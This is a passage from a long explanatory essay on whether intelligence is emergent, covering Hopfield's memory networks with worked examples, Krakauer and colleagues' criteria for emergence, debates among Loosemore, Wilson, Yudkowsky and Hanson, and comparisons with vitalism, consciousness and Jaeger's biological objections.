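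Anderson was cautious about extending his argument to living things, writing that there might be "no useful parallel" between the simple physical cases and truly complex biological ones. His essay gives reason to expect that intelligence needs its own concepts, but it does not describe a mental ability arising from simple parts.

### A memory made of simple units

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), the physicist John Hopfield asked whether a large collection of simple neurons could compute without anyone designing a circuit for it. The work earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He concentrated on recalling a whole memory from part of it. His example was a reference to a 1941 physics article by Kramers and Wannier. Given only "& Wannier, (1941)", a good memory should produce the full reference, ideally even if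 "Wannier" is misspelled "Vannier".

Each unit in Hopfield's network has one of two values. He mostly used 0 and 1, but he noted that +1 and −1 allow more storage, and they also make the arithmetic easier. Each pair of units has a connection with a number called its weight. A positive weight pushes the two units towards the same value, and a negative weight towards opposite values. To update a unit, you multiply every other unit's value by the weight that connects the two, then add the results. If the total is positive, the unit becomes +1, and if negative, −1. The units update one at a time, in random order.

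To store a pattern, you set the weight between each pair of units to the product of their values in that pattern. No unit is connected to itself. In the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), the first two units have the same value, so the weight between them is 1. The first and third have opposite values, so the weight between them is −1.

Suppose the network starts from a damaged copy, (1, −1, −1, −1), and the second unit updates first. The first unit contributes 1 × 1 = 1, and the third and fourth each contribute −1 × −1 = 1. The total is 3, so the second unit becomes 1, which restores the memory. The order of updates makes no difference here, because any other unit would have kept its value if it had updated first.

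To explain why this works, Hopfield defined a quantity that he called energy, by analogy with physics. Multiplying the weight between two units by both their values gives a product for each pair. The energy is minus the sum of these products, or *E* = −Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ, where *w* stands for a weight and *s* for a unit's value. The energy is low when the units have the values that the weights push them towards.

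| Pair of units | Weight | Product before the update | Product after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Energy** | | **0** | **−6** |

When a unit changes, the energy falls by the change in the unit's value times its total input. Here the value rose by 2 and the input was 3, so the energy fell by 6. A unit only changes to match the sign of its input, so this product is always positive and every change lowers the energy. The network has a limited number of possible states, so the energy cannot fall for ever and the network must settle. This holds for networks of any size, as long as the weight between each pair of units is the same in both directions.

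To store several memories, you add together the weights that each would need alone, which makes the memories interfere with one another. In a network of 100 units with values of 0 or 1 and 10 random memories, the memory being recalled pushes each unit towards its correct value with an average strength of 50, while the other nine add random pushes with a typical size of about 21. Hopfield calculated that each unit would be wrong just under 1 per cent of the time, leaving about 40 per cent of memories with no errors. In his simulation, about 60 per cent of memories had no errors.

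He found that a network can hold about 0.15 memories per unit before the errors become severe. A network of 100 units nearly always recalled 5 memories perfectly. When it held 15 memories, about half came back with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest turned into something quite different. When he started a network of 30 units and 5 memories from random states, about 10 per cent of the trials ended in false memories, which were stable states with no obvious meaning.

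Hopfield's network still worked after considerable changes to its parts. It made more errors when he replaced each weight with just its sign or, in other tests, let connections run in only one direction. He compared this with sound, which depends on molecules colliding but hardly at all on the exact forces between them. If memory survives changes to the details of the parts, those details don't explain it, which is perhaps the best reason to want a higher-level explanation of a mental ability.

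The network also carries out an algorithm, a word Hopfield used for both the storage rule and the update rule. Each unit adds up its inputs and takes the sign, which at the level of the whole network amounts to finding a stored pattern close to the input. The energy argument connects these two descriptions, so anyone who complains that "emergence" explains nothing has an explanation to examine in this case.

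Hopfield's simulations are also relevant to the threshold view. He gave some 30-unit networks random weights and started them from random states. These networks usually settled too, and for one set of weights, all 50 trials ended in one of two or three states. However, those states were not memories of anything. The networks tended to settle because they had many interacting units, but they also needed the right weights to form a useful memory.

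*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) makes a similar case for today's much larger networks. A network that has learned to recognise cats can recognise cats it has never seen, and this ability belongs to the whole network rather than any one unit. Havlík contrasts such networks with traditional programs, whose rules a person can follow one by one. He concludes that nobody can derive the network's overall behaviour analytically from its units, and that its abilities are emergent in the same way as phenomena in physics and biology.

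Havlík is right that the ability belongs to the whole, but the contrast with algorithms is weaker than it looks. He accepts that a trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, apart from tiny rounding errors and any randomness engineers add. The network therefore follows a definite procedure, even if nobody can describe it in terms of cats.

He also cites evidence that changing one starting weight by a ten-billionth can affect the trained network as much as choosing all new starting weights. This makes individual weights practically impossible to predict. But networks trained from different random starting points commonly learn the same task about equally well, so the ability can be much more predictable than the weights.

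### Conditions for emergence

Krakauer and colleagues list Hopfield's memory among their examples of emergence, and it fits their requirement of coarse-graining well. In the four-unit network, the useful summary variable is the number of units that match the stored pattern. If any three match, the network will restore the pattern. If only two match, the starting state is equally close to the pattern and to its mirror image (−1, −1, 1, 1), which is also stable, and the outcome depends on which unit updates first.

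Coarse-graining is their minimum requirement. They add that people typically speak of emergence when at least some of five further conditions hold:

- **Scaling:** adding more parts of the same kind produces a new organisation, which allows a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly or abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and the new state needs a new description.
- **Compression:** the system forms compressed representations inside itself and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
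- **Novel bases:** the system finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
- **Generalisation:** abilities that it gained from one task help it with different tasks.

Krakauer and colleagues apply these conditions to double descent, in which a neural network's errors on new examples can fall, then rise, then fall again as the network gets bigger. Some researchers had taken this as a sign of emergence, but Krakauer's group disagrees because fitting simple curves to data can produce the same effect. They are more impressed by work in progress by Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard, who found that the statistical pattern of a network's weights changes form at the point where the errors peak. This is evidence that the network reorganises internally, which test scores alone cannot show. However, Krakauer's group does not say how many of the five conditions are enough, so two people could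 agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether its abilities are emergent.

The paper also distinguishes two kinds of emergence by where the complexity comes from. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour. When quartz is squeezed, for example, its silicon and oxygen atoms collectively produce a voltage, an effect that nobody designed or selected. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system takes in structured information from a complex environment, as brains, economies and language models do.

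Krakauer and colleagues set a higher standard of evidence for emergence in "knowledge-in" systems, which take in knowledge that already exists. Language models are an example, since training adjusts each of their weights individually, using text in which people have written down much of what they know. The more of the world the text describes, the less surprising the model's abilities are. At the extreme, the model could match every detail of the text without forming any summary of its own. A sudden improvement wouldn't be strong evidence of emergence either, since an ordinary program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last piece.

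Hopfield's network makes it hard to sort whole systems into these two kinds. Its memories are knowledge that someone put in, but its ability to repair a damaged memory comes from how the units interact, not from any of the stored patterns. The distinction is more useful for asking where each part of an ability came from. It does not tell us whether a system is intelligent, because two networks with identical weights would solve the same problems even if one had learned its weights and an engineer had typed in the other's.

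### The calculator objection

Even if a language model has emergent capabilities, Krakauer and colleagues would not necessarily call it intelligent. A capability is success at some task, and it is emergent if it relies on new coarse-grained representations. Emergent intelligence means using such representations to do "more with less". Their example is the inverse-square law. Once you know that gravity becomes four times weaker at twice the distance, you can apply the same idea to electric forces, light and sound.

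Krakauer and colleagues also describe an experiment on learning from instructions. Monkeys and people learned two sets of associations between arbitrary symbols by trial and error, and groups of neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, came to represent which set applied. A spoken explanation could produce the same organisation in a person within minutes. Krakauer's group wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated anything like this in a language model. They also expect language models to beat people at many tasks, as calculators do at arithmetic, so impressive results alone would not change their minds.

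Their calculator example is also their main argument against equating intelligence with a stock of good methods. One of the calculator's methods, an algorithm called CORDIC, finds sines and cosines through a series of smaller and smaller rotations, using little more than addition.

Suppose a calculator had a million more functions, covering medicine, law and engineering. It would be far more useful, but someone would still have to choose the right function for each problem. A person who wants to know how much paint to buy decides to multiply the wall's height by its width, and the calculator only does the multiplication. If no function fitted a new problem, the calculator could not adapt one. So the objection refutes the claim that any large enough collection of useful algorithms is intelligent.

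It refutes the algorithmic view only if no algorithm can choose, adapt or compare methods. Krakauer and colleagues do not claim this, and one of the three, Melanie Mitchell, worked with Douglas Hofstadter to develop Copycat, a program that draws analogies. It solves puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?" and usually answers *ijl*. Copycat's analogies are both algorithmic and emergent, because each answer forms from the combined work of many small pieces of code that run in a partly random order, each looking for some relation between letters.

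Copycat only handles short strings of letters, so it doesn't prove that an algorithm could draw every analogy a scientist draws. But it does indicate what the calculator lacks. A defender of the algorithmic view has to include algorithms that work on other algorithms and explain how they all fit together. That explanation will closely resemble the emergentist's account of suitable organisation.

### Loosemore's argument against top-down design

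An emergentist could accept all this and still doubt that anyone can design an intelligent system by deciding what it should do and then working out the parts. Loosemore (2006) argued this at length on a mailing list about advanced AI (*Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*).

1. Systems of many simple units that interact and adapt often show overall regularities that nobody can derive mathematically from the rules for the units.
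2. An intelligent system has to learn, form its own concepts and deal with a real environment, and the mechanisms for doing this are the kind that produce such behaviour.
3. Designers often choose the parts to resemble the behaviour they want from the whole. For example, they want a machine that weighs evidence by the laws of probability, so they build it from components that do the same.
4. In complex systems the parts and the whole usually behave very differently, so the designers have no good reason to expect this to work.

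Richard Loosemore used Conway's Game of Life as an example. He thought no one would ever find a formula that takes the game's rule and lists all the regular patterns it produces, such as the "glider guns" that keep firing off gliders. He proposed instead that researchers build large numbers of complete designs and test how they behave. He said there were "overwhelming indications" that intelligent systems must be complex in this sense, but he did not claim to have proved it.

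Landgrebe and Smith go much further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that machines as intelligent as people are impossible, because human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and mathematics cannot model such a system in a form that runs on a computer. Loosemore explicitly rejected their conclusion. It also depends on the premise that a machine can be intelligent only by modelling the brain. On the definition used here, a machine that reached its goals in some other way would count as intelligent.

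Loosemore was right that no general method can predict everything that happens in the Game of Life. But people have designed things in it from the top down, including the computers made of gliders. The designers decided what the whole should do, then spaced the gliders so they would meet only in ways the designers understood. Similarly, no method can predict what every possible program will do, but programmers can still write programs that work because they choose ones they can understand.

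Hopfield also began with the overall behaviour he wanted and found rules for the units that would produce it. His proof that the network settles into a stable state requires the weight between any two units to be the same in both directions. When he dropped that condition, he had to rely on simulations, and some networks cycled between states or wandered near one. Loosemore could fairly reply that recalling patterns is a small part of intelligence, and that a full system would be much more like the networks Hopfield's proof doesn't cover.

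In the same debate, Michael Wilson argued more generally in *RE: Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* (2005) that designers need to predict only a few properties of an AI, above all that its goals stay within certain bounds, and that they can make this possible by restricting how its components interact. He was giving his own view and, to a lesser extent, that of the Singularity Institute, which worked on making advanced AI safe. He admitted that nobody yet had a practical design. He thought people could probably build an AI through "emergence", given enough computing power, neuroscience or luck, but that this would be a very bad idea because the AI's goals would probably conflict with ours.

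Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also worked at the institute, defended designing from an ideal theory. Loosemore had compared believers in probability theory to ancient astronomers, who could fit any planet's path by adding more epicycles (circles moving on circles). *Re: The Relevance of Complex Systems* (Loosemore, 2005) quotes Yudkowsky's reply, which used the same comparison to defend probability theory. Even if we had to approximate planets' elliptical paths with epicycles because ellipses took too much computation, we would make better approximations if we knew the true paths were ellipses. Yudkowsky thought that probability theory similarly defines what a practical reasoning method should approximate. He also asked for one predictive equation about minds from the study of complex systems. Loosemore gave none and said the request missed his point, which was about the whole approach. Yudkowsky's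 answer is a good reason to study the ideal, but it does not show that a system will approximate the ideal just because its components are built to.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested how much a lack of shortcuts limits prediction. They studied the 256 simplest cellular automata, each a row of cells with values 0 or 1, where a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Like the R pentomino, some of these systems seem to allow no shortcut to their exact future state. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks and looked for a rule that would predict a summary of each block without tracking the individual cells. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 automata.

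Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But three 1s in a row can appear only where there were five in a row one step earlier. A long run of 1s therefore loses a cell from each end at every step, so you can predict when it will disappear without tracking the random-looking cells around it.

This means we may be able to predict what matters about a system even when nobody can derive its exact behaviour. However, no one has proved that rule 146 lacks a shortcut. Rule 110 does lack one, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found only a trivial predictable summary for it, that a certain five-cell pattern never appears after the start. They found no summary for 16 of the rules. We have to study intelligent systems to learn whether their important properties are more like the runs of 1s in rule 146 or the details of rule 110.

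Loosemore proposed tools that would let a researcher compare 100 different designs in a week. Wilson (2005), in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, objected that 100 designs made that quickly would have to be either very simple or very similar, and that the number of possible designs is enormous. Douglas Lenat had already tested hundreds of hand-written rules of thumb in a program called Eurisko, largely by trial and error.

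The method that has since produced the most capable AI systems differs from what either side proposed. Engineers specify a measure of overall performance, such as how well a network predicts the next word. The training procedure then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would improve or worsen overall performance, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that helps. This avoids much of Loosemore's difficulty, because engineers can steer the whole network towards a goal without knowing in advance which weights will achieve it. But they still have to test the finished network to find out what else it does, much as he expected. Loosemore also said that no one could absolutely guarantee the good behaviour of an AI that was complex in his sense, and this training method provides no such guarantee.

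## What the history of vitalism implies about intelligence

By the late 1980s, engineers could build computers in which tens of thousands of processors worked at once. Some people hoped that a large enough network of artificial neurons on such a machine would start to think on its own. Daniel Hillis, who had designed one of these machines, discussed this hope in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988). He found it seductive because it would let people build an intelligence before they understood one, but he thought it was useless as a plan. Someone who knows only that minds are emergent does not know how to build one or why it would work.

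Hillis also suggested that the idea of emergent intelligence was popular because it let people accept that physical causes produce thought while denying that anyone could explain thought by taking it apart. For people who fear mechanical explanations of the mind, he wrote, our ignorance of how emergence works offers "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul". That comes close to accusing them of vitalism, as Eliezer Yudkowsky did openly nineteen years later.

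### An emergent foundation for symbolic thought

Hillis kept a role for emergence, proposing that the emergent part of a mind supports a symbolic part. He illustrated this with a parable, which he asked people to read as a story, not a theory. In the parable, some apes about two and a half million years ago had a habit of imitating one another's cries. The catchiest cries, or "songs", spread and combined, much as living things do. Some songs came to fit particular situations, such as finding food, so an ape that listened well could learn something useful. Apes that were better at remembering and understanding songs therefore did better. Eventually the songs became human knowledge and ways of reasoning, and the apes evolved brains large enough to hold them.

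Hillis compared this with the physicist Freeman Dyson's suggestion that life also began in two stages. At first, drops of oil without genes took in raw materials, grew and split. Later, DNA molecules infected the drops as parasites, and the two evolved into partners. By this comparison, asking whether intelligence is emergent or symbolic is like asking whether life is metabolism or genes. The rules of inheritance are simple enough to study without considering metabolism. Hillis thought researchers might likewise be able to study symbolic thought, and perhaps even recreate it, without understanding what supports it.

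Biochemists did work out much of metabolism, however, enzyme by enzyme, as they did with fermentation, so an emergent foundation for thought may also contain procedures that people can identify. Hillis expected that anyone building an intelligent machine would need to understand at least some of the principles of thought, and he tried to quantify the problem. Experiments suggested that people memorise at most about one item per second, each containing less than 100 bits of information. A twenty-year-old who had learned at that rate for sixteen hours a day, and forgotten nothing, would know less than 50 billion bits. Hillis estimated that an intelligent machine would need a billion bits, give or take a factor of a hundred, though he admitted that the upper limit would have to rise a good deal if brains store images directly.

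He also gave an example of how useful partial understanding can be. To simulate a flowing liquid, physicists can use imaginary particles that all have the same mass and speed, move along a hexagonal grid and bounce off one another like billiard balls. Real molecules don't behave this way, but the simulation still produces realistic whirlpools and turbulence, largely because it conserves energy and the number of particles. Emergence helped the physicists who designed it because they already knew a lot about fluids and could choose which features of real molecules mattered enough to keep.

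### Whether "emergence" explains anything

*The Futility of Emergence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) presents emergence as a current theory with the same flaw as vitalism. Nearly everything larger than a quark arises from interactions between smaller parts, so calling a market crash "emergent" tells us little more than that it has parts that interact. Someone who learns that intelligence is emergent can make no new predictions about how minds behave, but may feel that it has been explained.

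He objected to the noun "emergence", but not to the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows. For example, chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, and physicists have a detailed mathematical theory of those interactions. He suggested deleting "emergent" from a sentence such as "human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" and checking whether any information is lost. He also suggested replacing the word with "magical" and checking whether the sentence still fits the same facts. For an ant colony, he preferred to say that models containing only individual ants can predict some of what the colony does. That claim could be false, so people learn something if it is true.

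*Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User* (2024) cites the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who objected to people using emergence to fill the "explanatory gap" between a machine and a mind. The paper itself concludes that emergence is a placeholder from which nothing follows.

Yudkowsky's readers have disputed the essay ever since. DragonGod's *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* (2017) compared "emergent" with "recursive", which describes a procedure that applies itself to smaller versions of the same problem. Quicksort, for example, sorts a list by dividing it into low and high items and then sorting each part the same way. Knowing that quicksort is recursive is not enough to write the program, but it narrows down how it could work. DragonGod argued that saying consciousness emerges from the brain is similarly informative, because it predicts that single neurons are not conscious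 at all.

One commenter answered that this definition lets in too much. A brain weighs more than a kilogram and no neuron does, so weighing more than a kilogram would be an emergent property of brains, just as the ability to appreciate Mozart is. Calling consciousness emergent in this sense also adds nothing new, since everyone already knew that brains are conscious and believed that neurons are not. The comparison with recursion is still reasonable, but "recursive" is more useful because it describes something definite about the steps, while "emergent" means only that the parts interact in some way.

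Calling something emergent can also rule out explanations. If a traffic jam is emergent in the sense many readers had in mind, there is no crash at the front of it, and the jam comes from many cars slowing down for one another. People once thought the queen directed a bee colony, and calling the colony's behaviour emergent denies this. Calling intelligence emergent denies that it comes from a soul or from a central part of the brain that thinks for the rest. This is informative for anyone who believed in either, but not for someone who already accepts that neurons produce intelligence and wants to know how.

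The programmer Eric Raymond gave a more ambitious definition, in which calling intelligence emergent means that no possible account could explain it using only neurons or groups of neurons. Yudkowsky replied that many people had told him the word had a useful meaning, but a different one every time. That is a fair criticism of the word, but it doesn't answer Raymond's claim. The explanation of Hopfield's memory network did need more than a list of units, because it referred to stored patterns and to the energy of the whole network. Raymond's claim describes what a good explanation will contain, but somebody still has to find the patterns and the energy.

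One reader offered superconductivity and ferromagnetism, the magnetism of a bar magnet, as perfect examples of emergence. Yudkowsky agreed and added, "So are non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism. That's the problem." A word that fits both a property and its absence conveys no information. Another reader objected that "emergence" does not fit the absence, because an ordinary piece of metal consists of smaller pieces that are not superconducting either, so nothing new appears in the whole.

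Later readers noticed that they may have been talking about different things. If "non-superconductivity" just means that a metal lacks superconductivity, the objection is right. But if it means ordinary conduction, with resistance, that also depends on how electrons interact with many atoms, and a single atom does not conduct in any useful sense. Both kinds of conduction are then emergent, which is consistent but makes the word "emergent" less informative.

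In 1957, John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained superconductivity by showing that electrons in a cold metal can form pairs, and that all the pairs share one collective state that small disturbances cannot break up. This is the kind of specific model that Yudkowsky wanted to see after the words "emerges from". It also describes the metal at a higher level, in terms of the pairs and their shared state, so an emergentist can be equally happy with it.

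A blogger called XiXiDu turned the argument against its author in a parody, *The Futility of Intelligence*, which replaces "emergence" with "intelligence" throughout. XiXiDu suggests that predicting an AI will defeat us because of its superior intelligence is no more informative than predicting it will do so by "superior magic." A commenter replied that saying a cheetah won a race because it was fast does explain something, since it rules out a head start and lazy opponents, even though we can still ask about its muscles. He proposed that an explanation is empty only when it explains something at one level by something else at the same level.

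By that rule, "intelligence emerges from neurons" has some content because it refers to a lower level, but it is about as informative as "the cheetah is fast because of its body". A few people have come close to treating such a sentence as a full explanation, although some readers doubted that anyone does. In an interview about his book *Emergence*, the science writer Steven Johnson called emergence "something magical that happens in certain systems", though he went on to describe ants following simple rules.

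### The argument from vitalism

The history of vitalism also supports a larger argument, about what intelligence is rather than which words explain it. One recent version appears in an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares in 2025. Step by step, it goes roughly like this:

1. Some very able scientists, such as Kelvin, believed that living bodies needed something beyond ordinary physics and chemistry, because they could not see how ordinary matter could do what bodies do.
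2. They were wrong, and people have since explained many other things that once seemed just as mysterious, including fire and the stars.
3. The mystery in these cases came from people's ignorance, not from the things themselves.
4. Intelligence seems mysterious now because we know little about how brains produce it, which is the position Kelvin was in with bodies.
5. So intelligence very probably comes from ordinary parts too. People can in principle understand those parts, and engineers can in principle build machines that do the same things.

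The supplement gives the example of a coin that someone flips and hides. Your ignorance of how it landed is a fact about you, not the coin. This seems right, and it is enough to answer anyone who thinks intelligence must be special because nobody can see how it works. But our ignorance is not evidence that intelligence is ordinary, either. To support that claim, the argument relies on what the supplement calls a "winning streak" of mysteries that turned out to have ordinary explanations.

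#### Whether the record is a fair sample

If we choose our examples only from solved mysteries, the record will look perfect. A fairer method is to use a list made in advance. In 1880 the Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond gave a lecture on seven "world riddles" and declared three of them permanently beyond science: the ultimate nature of matter and force, the origin of motion, and the origin of simple sensations. The other four were the origin of life, the apparent purpose in nature, the origin of thought and language, and free will.

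Natural selection explains much of the apparent purpose in nature, but scientists are still working on how life began, and philosophers still argue about sensation and free will. The record of physical explanation is much less impressive when judged by these seven riddles. Still, nobody has solved any of them, or the mysteries of fire, stars and living bodies, by discovering an ingredient beyond physics.

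The history of vitalism gives us very good reason to expect that intelligence comes from ordinary parts. It gives us weaker reason to expect that people will understand how, since some old questions are still open.

*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from the same set of supplements, gives another reason to think people can understand intelligence. Fire burns in similar ways in many places, which suggested that a single process lay behind it. Last week's winning lottery numbers have no such process to discover. Intelligence looks more like fire, because it appears in every human population, and roughly the same genes that gave people brains for making stone axes also gave them brains that could invent nuclear reactors. If each task had needed its own specialised part of the brain, as bees have specialised abilities for building hives, there might have been no general principles to find.

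This is good evidence that there is something to understand, but not that the explanation is short. The supplement acknowledges that the machinery behind one behaviour may occur in a thousand different places in a language model, so a complete and short description of how the model works might not exist. It argues that understanding is still possible, because people understand fire even though nobody can predict where each ember from a burning log will go. We can reasonably hope for the same with intelligence, provided that the things we most want to know about a mind are more like how fire burns than where each ember goes.

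#### Whether emergentists are a target

An emergentist can accept every step of the argument. Even C. D. Broad, who thought nobody could deduce life from chemistry, rejected the vital force. The supplement's account of life, in which living things consist of "bits of machinery that are not themselves lifelike", could also describe weak emergence.

The argument counts against the view that no machine could ever be intelligent because intelligence needs something that matter cannot supply. It also counts, less directly, against the claim that intelligence is strongly emergent. Broad made the same claim about living bodies, and the evidence has gone against him.

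Someone who says "intelligence is emergent" and asks no further questions makes a different mistake. They need not believe in any extra ingredient, so the failure of vitalism does not show that their claim is false. Yudkowsky complains that they stop too early. The naturalist Blumenbach avoided this mistake by admitting that his term "formative drive" explained nothing, and an emergentist can do the same by using "emergent" only as a label for something to investigate.

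#### From mechanisms to algorithms

Even if intelligence consists of ordinary mechanisms, it doesn't follow that it consists of algorithms. Biologists replaced the vital force with mechanisms, and only some of those are easy to describe as procedures. A cell copies DNA by a rule simple enough to follow on paper. But a protein folds into its shape because of forces among its atoms and the surrounding water. A computer can calculate that shape, but the protein doesn't carry out the computer's steps to reach it.

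The algorithmic view therefore needs a further premise, which could be that intelligence depends only on which outputs a system produces from which inputs, and that some definite procedure could produce the same outputs. This is more plausible for intelligence than for life as a whole. A simulated stomach cannot digest anything, but a program that reliably finds the same chess moves as a person is just as good at chess, whatever physical process the person's brain uses to find them.

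Chess is the most relevant item on the supplement's list of former mysteries because it involves a mental ability rather than a chemical reaction. People once regarded it as a clear case of thinking, and programmers explained how to play it well by writing down procedures, though one game proves little about the rest of intelligence.

Even with the further premise, the conclusion could be true but uninteresting. A program that tracked every atom in a brain would be an algorithm, but it would tell us very little about how the brain solves problems. If the algorithmic view is right, we should expect to find useful algorithms that people can describe in terms of the problem. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* offers modest evidence that brains contain procedures of this kind. Some people with amnesia tell the same joke, word for word, on several occasions. Their brains cannot be in exactly the same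 state each time, so some calculation must give the same result despite the small differences. Your mother can also predict your behaviour better than the best formal models of your brain can, so a useful summary of you exists even though no scientist has written it down.

### Consciousness and the comparison with life

People often use the failure of vitalism against those who think that science cannot explain consciousness. David Chalmers, who thinks that consciousness needs laws beyond those of physics, answers that the two cases are different. The vitalists doubted that physical mechanisms could perform the functions of living things, such as growth, reproduction and adaptive behaviour. Once biologists found those mechanisms, a vital force had nothing left to explain. Chalmers thinks that even if neuroscientists explained everything the brain does, including how it tells colours apart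 and reports on its own states, we could still ask why any of this comes with experience.

He calls this remaining question the hard problem of consciousness, and the questions about functions the easy problems, although they may take a century or more to answer. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) summarises the easy problems as questions of what and how, and the hard problem as a question of why.

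*The "Hard Problem" of Life* (2016) proposes that life poses a hard problem as well as easy ones. The hard problem is explaining how information can affect the world, and the paper suggests that known physical principles will probably not fully solve it. If so, biologists have not finished answering the vitalists' question. But affecting the world is something that information does, so this still seems to be a question about a function. The answer is also fairly clear in some cases. When lactose reaches *E. coli*, for example, the information that food has arrived switches genes on through ordinary chemistry.

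Chalmers's objection may well be right that consciousness is not comparable to life, but it doesn't apply to intelligence. Intelligence, in the sense used here, is a function, the ability to reach goals and solve problems. If someone explained in full how a system represents a new problem, finds a solution and learns from its mistakes, it would make little sense to ask whether the system was really solving problems.

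Even if solving problems requires consciousness, as a critic could argue, it may require consciousness only in a functional sense. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, from access consciousness, which a system has when information is available to it for reasoning and guiding action. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* considers whether artificial systems could have access consciousness when there is no reason to think they feel anything. If intelligence needs only access consciousness, the comparison with life still applies to all of it.

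### Organisms that make themselves

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Johannes Jaeger (2023) objects to the comparison on biological grounds. He is not a vitalist, since he accepts that organisms obey the laws of physics and contain the same chemical elements as other things. He thinks organisms are special because of how their parts are organised.

A living cell makes itself, and each part of the process depends on the others and helps to create them. Metabolism produces proteins, fats and other large molecules. The proteins must fold into the right shape to work, which requires controlled conditions inside the cell. The cell keeps those conditions steady by moving substances through its membrane, and the membrane and its pumps are made of the same molecules that metabolism produces.

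Jaeger thinks organisms get their goals from this organisation. An organism's first goal is to keep existing, and nobody gave it that goal. A bacterium that swims towards food is acting on its own behalf. An algorithm, by contrast, gets its instructions, data and objective from people, even when the objective is as broad as completing phrases. He also points out that engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs, whereas in a cell, the machinery that reads the DNA is itself a product of reading the DNA.

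He counts setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence, along with common sense, coping with ambiguity and creating new ways to represent knowledge. He therefore thinks present methods are extremely unlikely to produce general intelligence, however large the models become. Agency, he writes, "is not a matter of size or scale. It is a matter of organization." He clearly rejects the threshold view, but an emergentist could agree with this statement.

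Much of the disagreement comes from Jaeger's definition. Where a goal comes from and how well someone pursues it are different questions. A student who solves a problem in an examination shows intelligence even though the examiner chose the problem. Even if Jaeger is right that algorithms have no goals of their own, they could still be very good at reaching the goals people give them.

An organism's goals also may not come from inside it in the way Jaeger's argument requires. Bacteria swim towards food because ancestors that did so left more descendants, and Jaeger accepts that natural selection often produces such behaviour. He could answer that selection, unlike a programmer, is not an agent with purposes of its own. That difference is real, but it's hard to see why it would make the bacterium better at finding food.

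Jaeger also concedes that he sees no reason why algorithms could not imitate self-making, though he thinks the imitation would be incomplete and would not be alive. Researchers have known since the work of the computing pioneer John von Neumann that patterns in a cellular automaton can copy themselves, and others have written programs that change their own rules. Jaeger may be right that the imitation would not be alive, since a simulated cell makes no actual protein, but a proof found by a simulated mathematician would still be an actual proof.

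Jaeger makes some testable claims about what algorithms can do. He says that they cannot deal with ambiguity, and that a purely formal system contains no double meanings. Language models now explain puns and ask for clarification when a request is vague. Jaeger could call this mimicry, but a system that handles ambiguity well enough to solve the problem has the ability that matters for intelligence as defined here. His argument is a much stronger reason to doubt that such systems are alive than to doubt that they are intelligent.

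### Building minds without understanding them

Biologists could not build even a simple cell's genome until they understood a good deal about DNA, but AI researchers have built systems well before understanding how they work. Yudkowsky criticised this approach in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008). He recalled a man telling him that neural networks were wonderful because they solve problems and nobody has any idea how. Yudkowsky answered that not knowing how your AI works is bad, because your ignorance cannot be what makes it work and you could not predict that it would do anything good.

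He then listed five plans for building an AI without understanding intelligence:

- buy as much computing power as a human brain has and run the best neural network algorithms on it;
- wait for the internet to become complex enough;
- give a computer an enormous number of common-sense facts;
- copy a human brain part by part;
- evolve an AI by simulating natural selection.

He granted that copying a brain and evolving an AI would eventually work, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. But he thought all five plans appealed to people mainly because they avoided the real problem. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who memorised what various acids do and struggled to make the Philosopher's Stone. Once scientists had some insight into chemistry, everything became much easier.

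The economist Robin Hanson, who was debating the future of AI with Yudkowsky at the time, replied that some systems are just "a mass of details", and that mastering them means mastering the details. Yudkowsky said this conflated whether there are compact insights about intelligence with whether anyone will find them soon. The day before, in *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson (2008) had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. He thought an AI would need a great deal of good content, and that its builders would have to find a way for it to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows.

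Engineers have since trained very capable networks without first discovering how intelligence works. They feed text into a fairly general design, an approach much like the one Hanson said would fail. But people wrote most of that text, so the networks inherit a large part of what humanity knows, as he said they must. In 1988, Hillis similarly expected that an emergent system would need "inoculating" with human knowledge, and thought the result would be a human intelligence living in an artificial mind.

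Yudkowsky's readers still disagree about whether this refutes him. His critics say he plainly expected large neural networks to fail unless someone first developed a theory of intelligence. They cite other essays from the period in which he wrote that he was "no fan of neurons" and mocked people who presented neural networks as a revolutionary new idea. One critic mentioned the Montgolfier brothers, who built a working hot-air balloon believing that smoke lifted it. The brothers had seen that light things rise over a fire, and they could experiment until something flew.

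His defenders answer that he was attacking a bad reason for confidence, namely that artificial networks resemble brains. He never told the man in the conversation that neural networks don't solve problems. They also point out that training searches through possible weights and keeps the changes that help, rather than simply running a fixed algorithm on a bigger machine. This makes it somewhat like evolution, one of the two plans he said would work.

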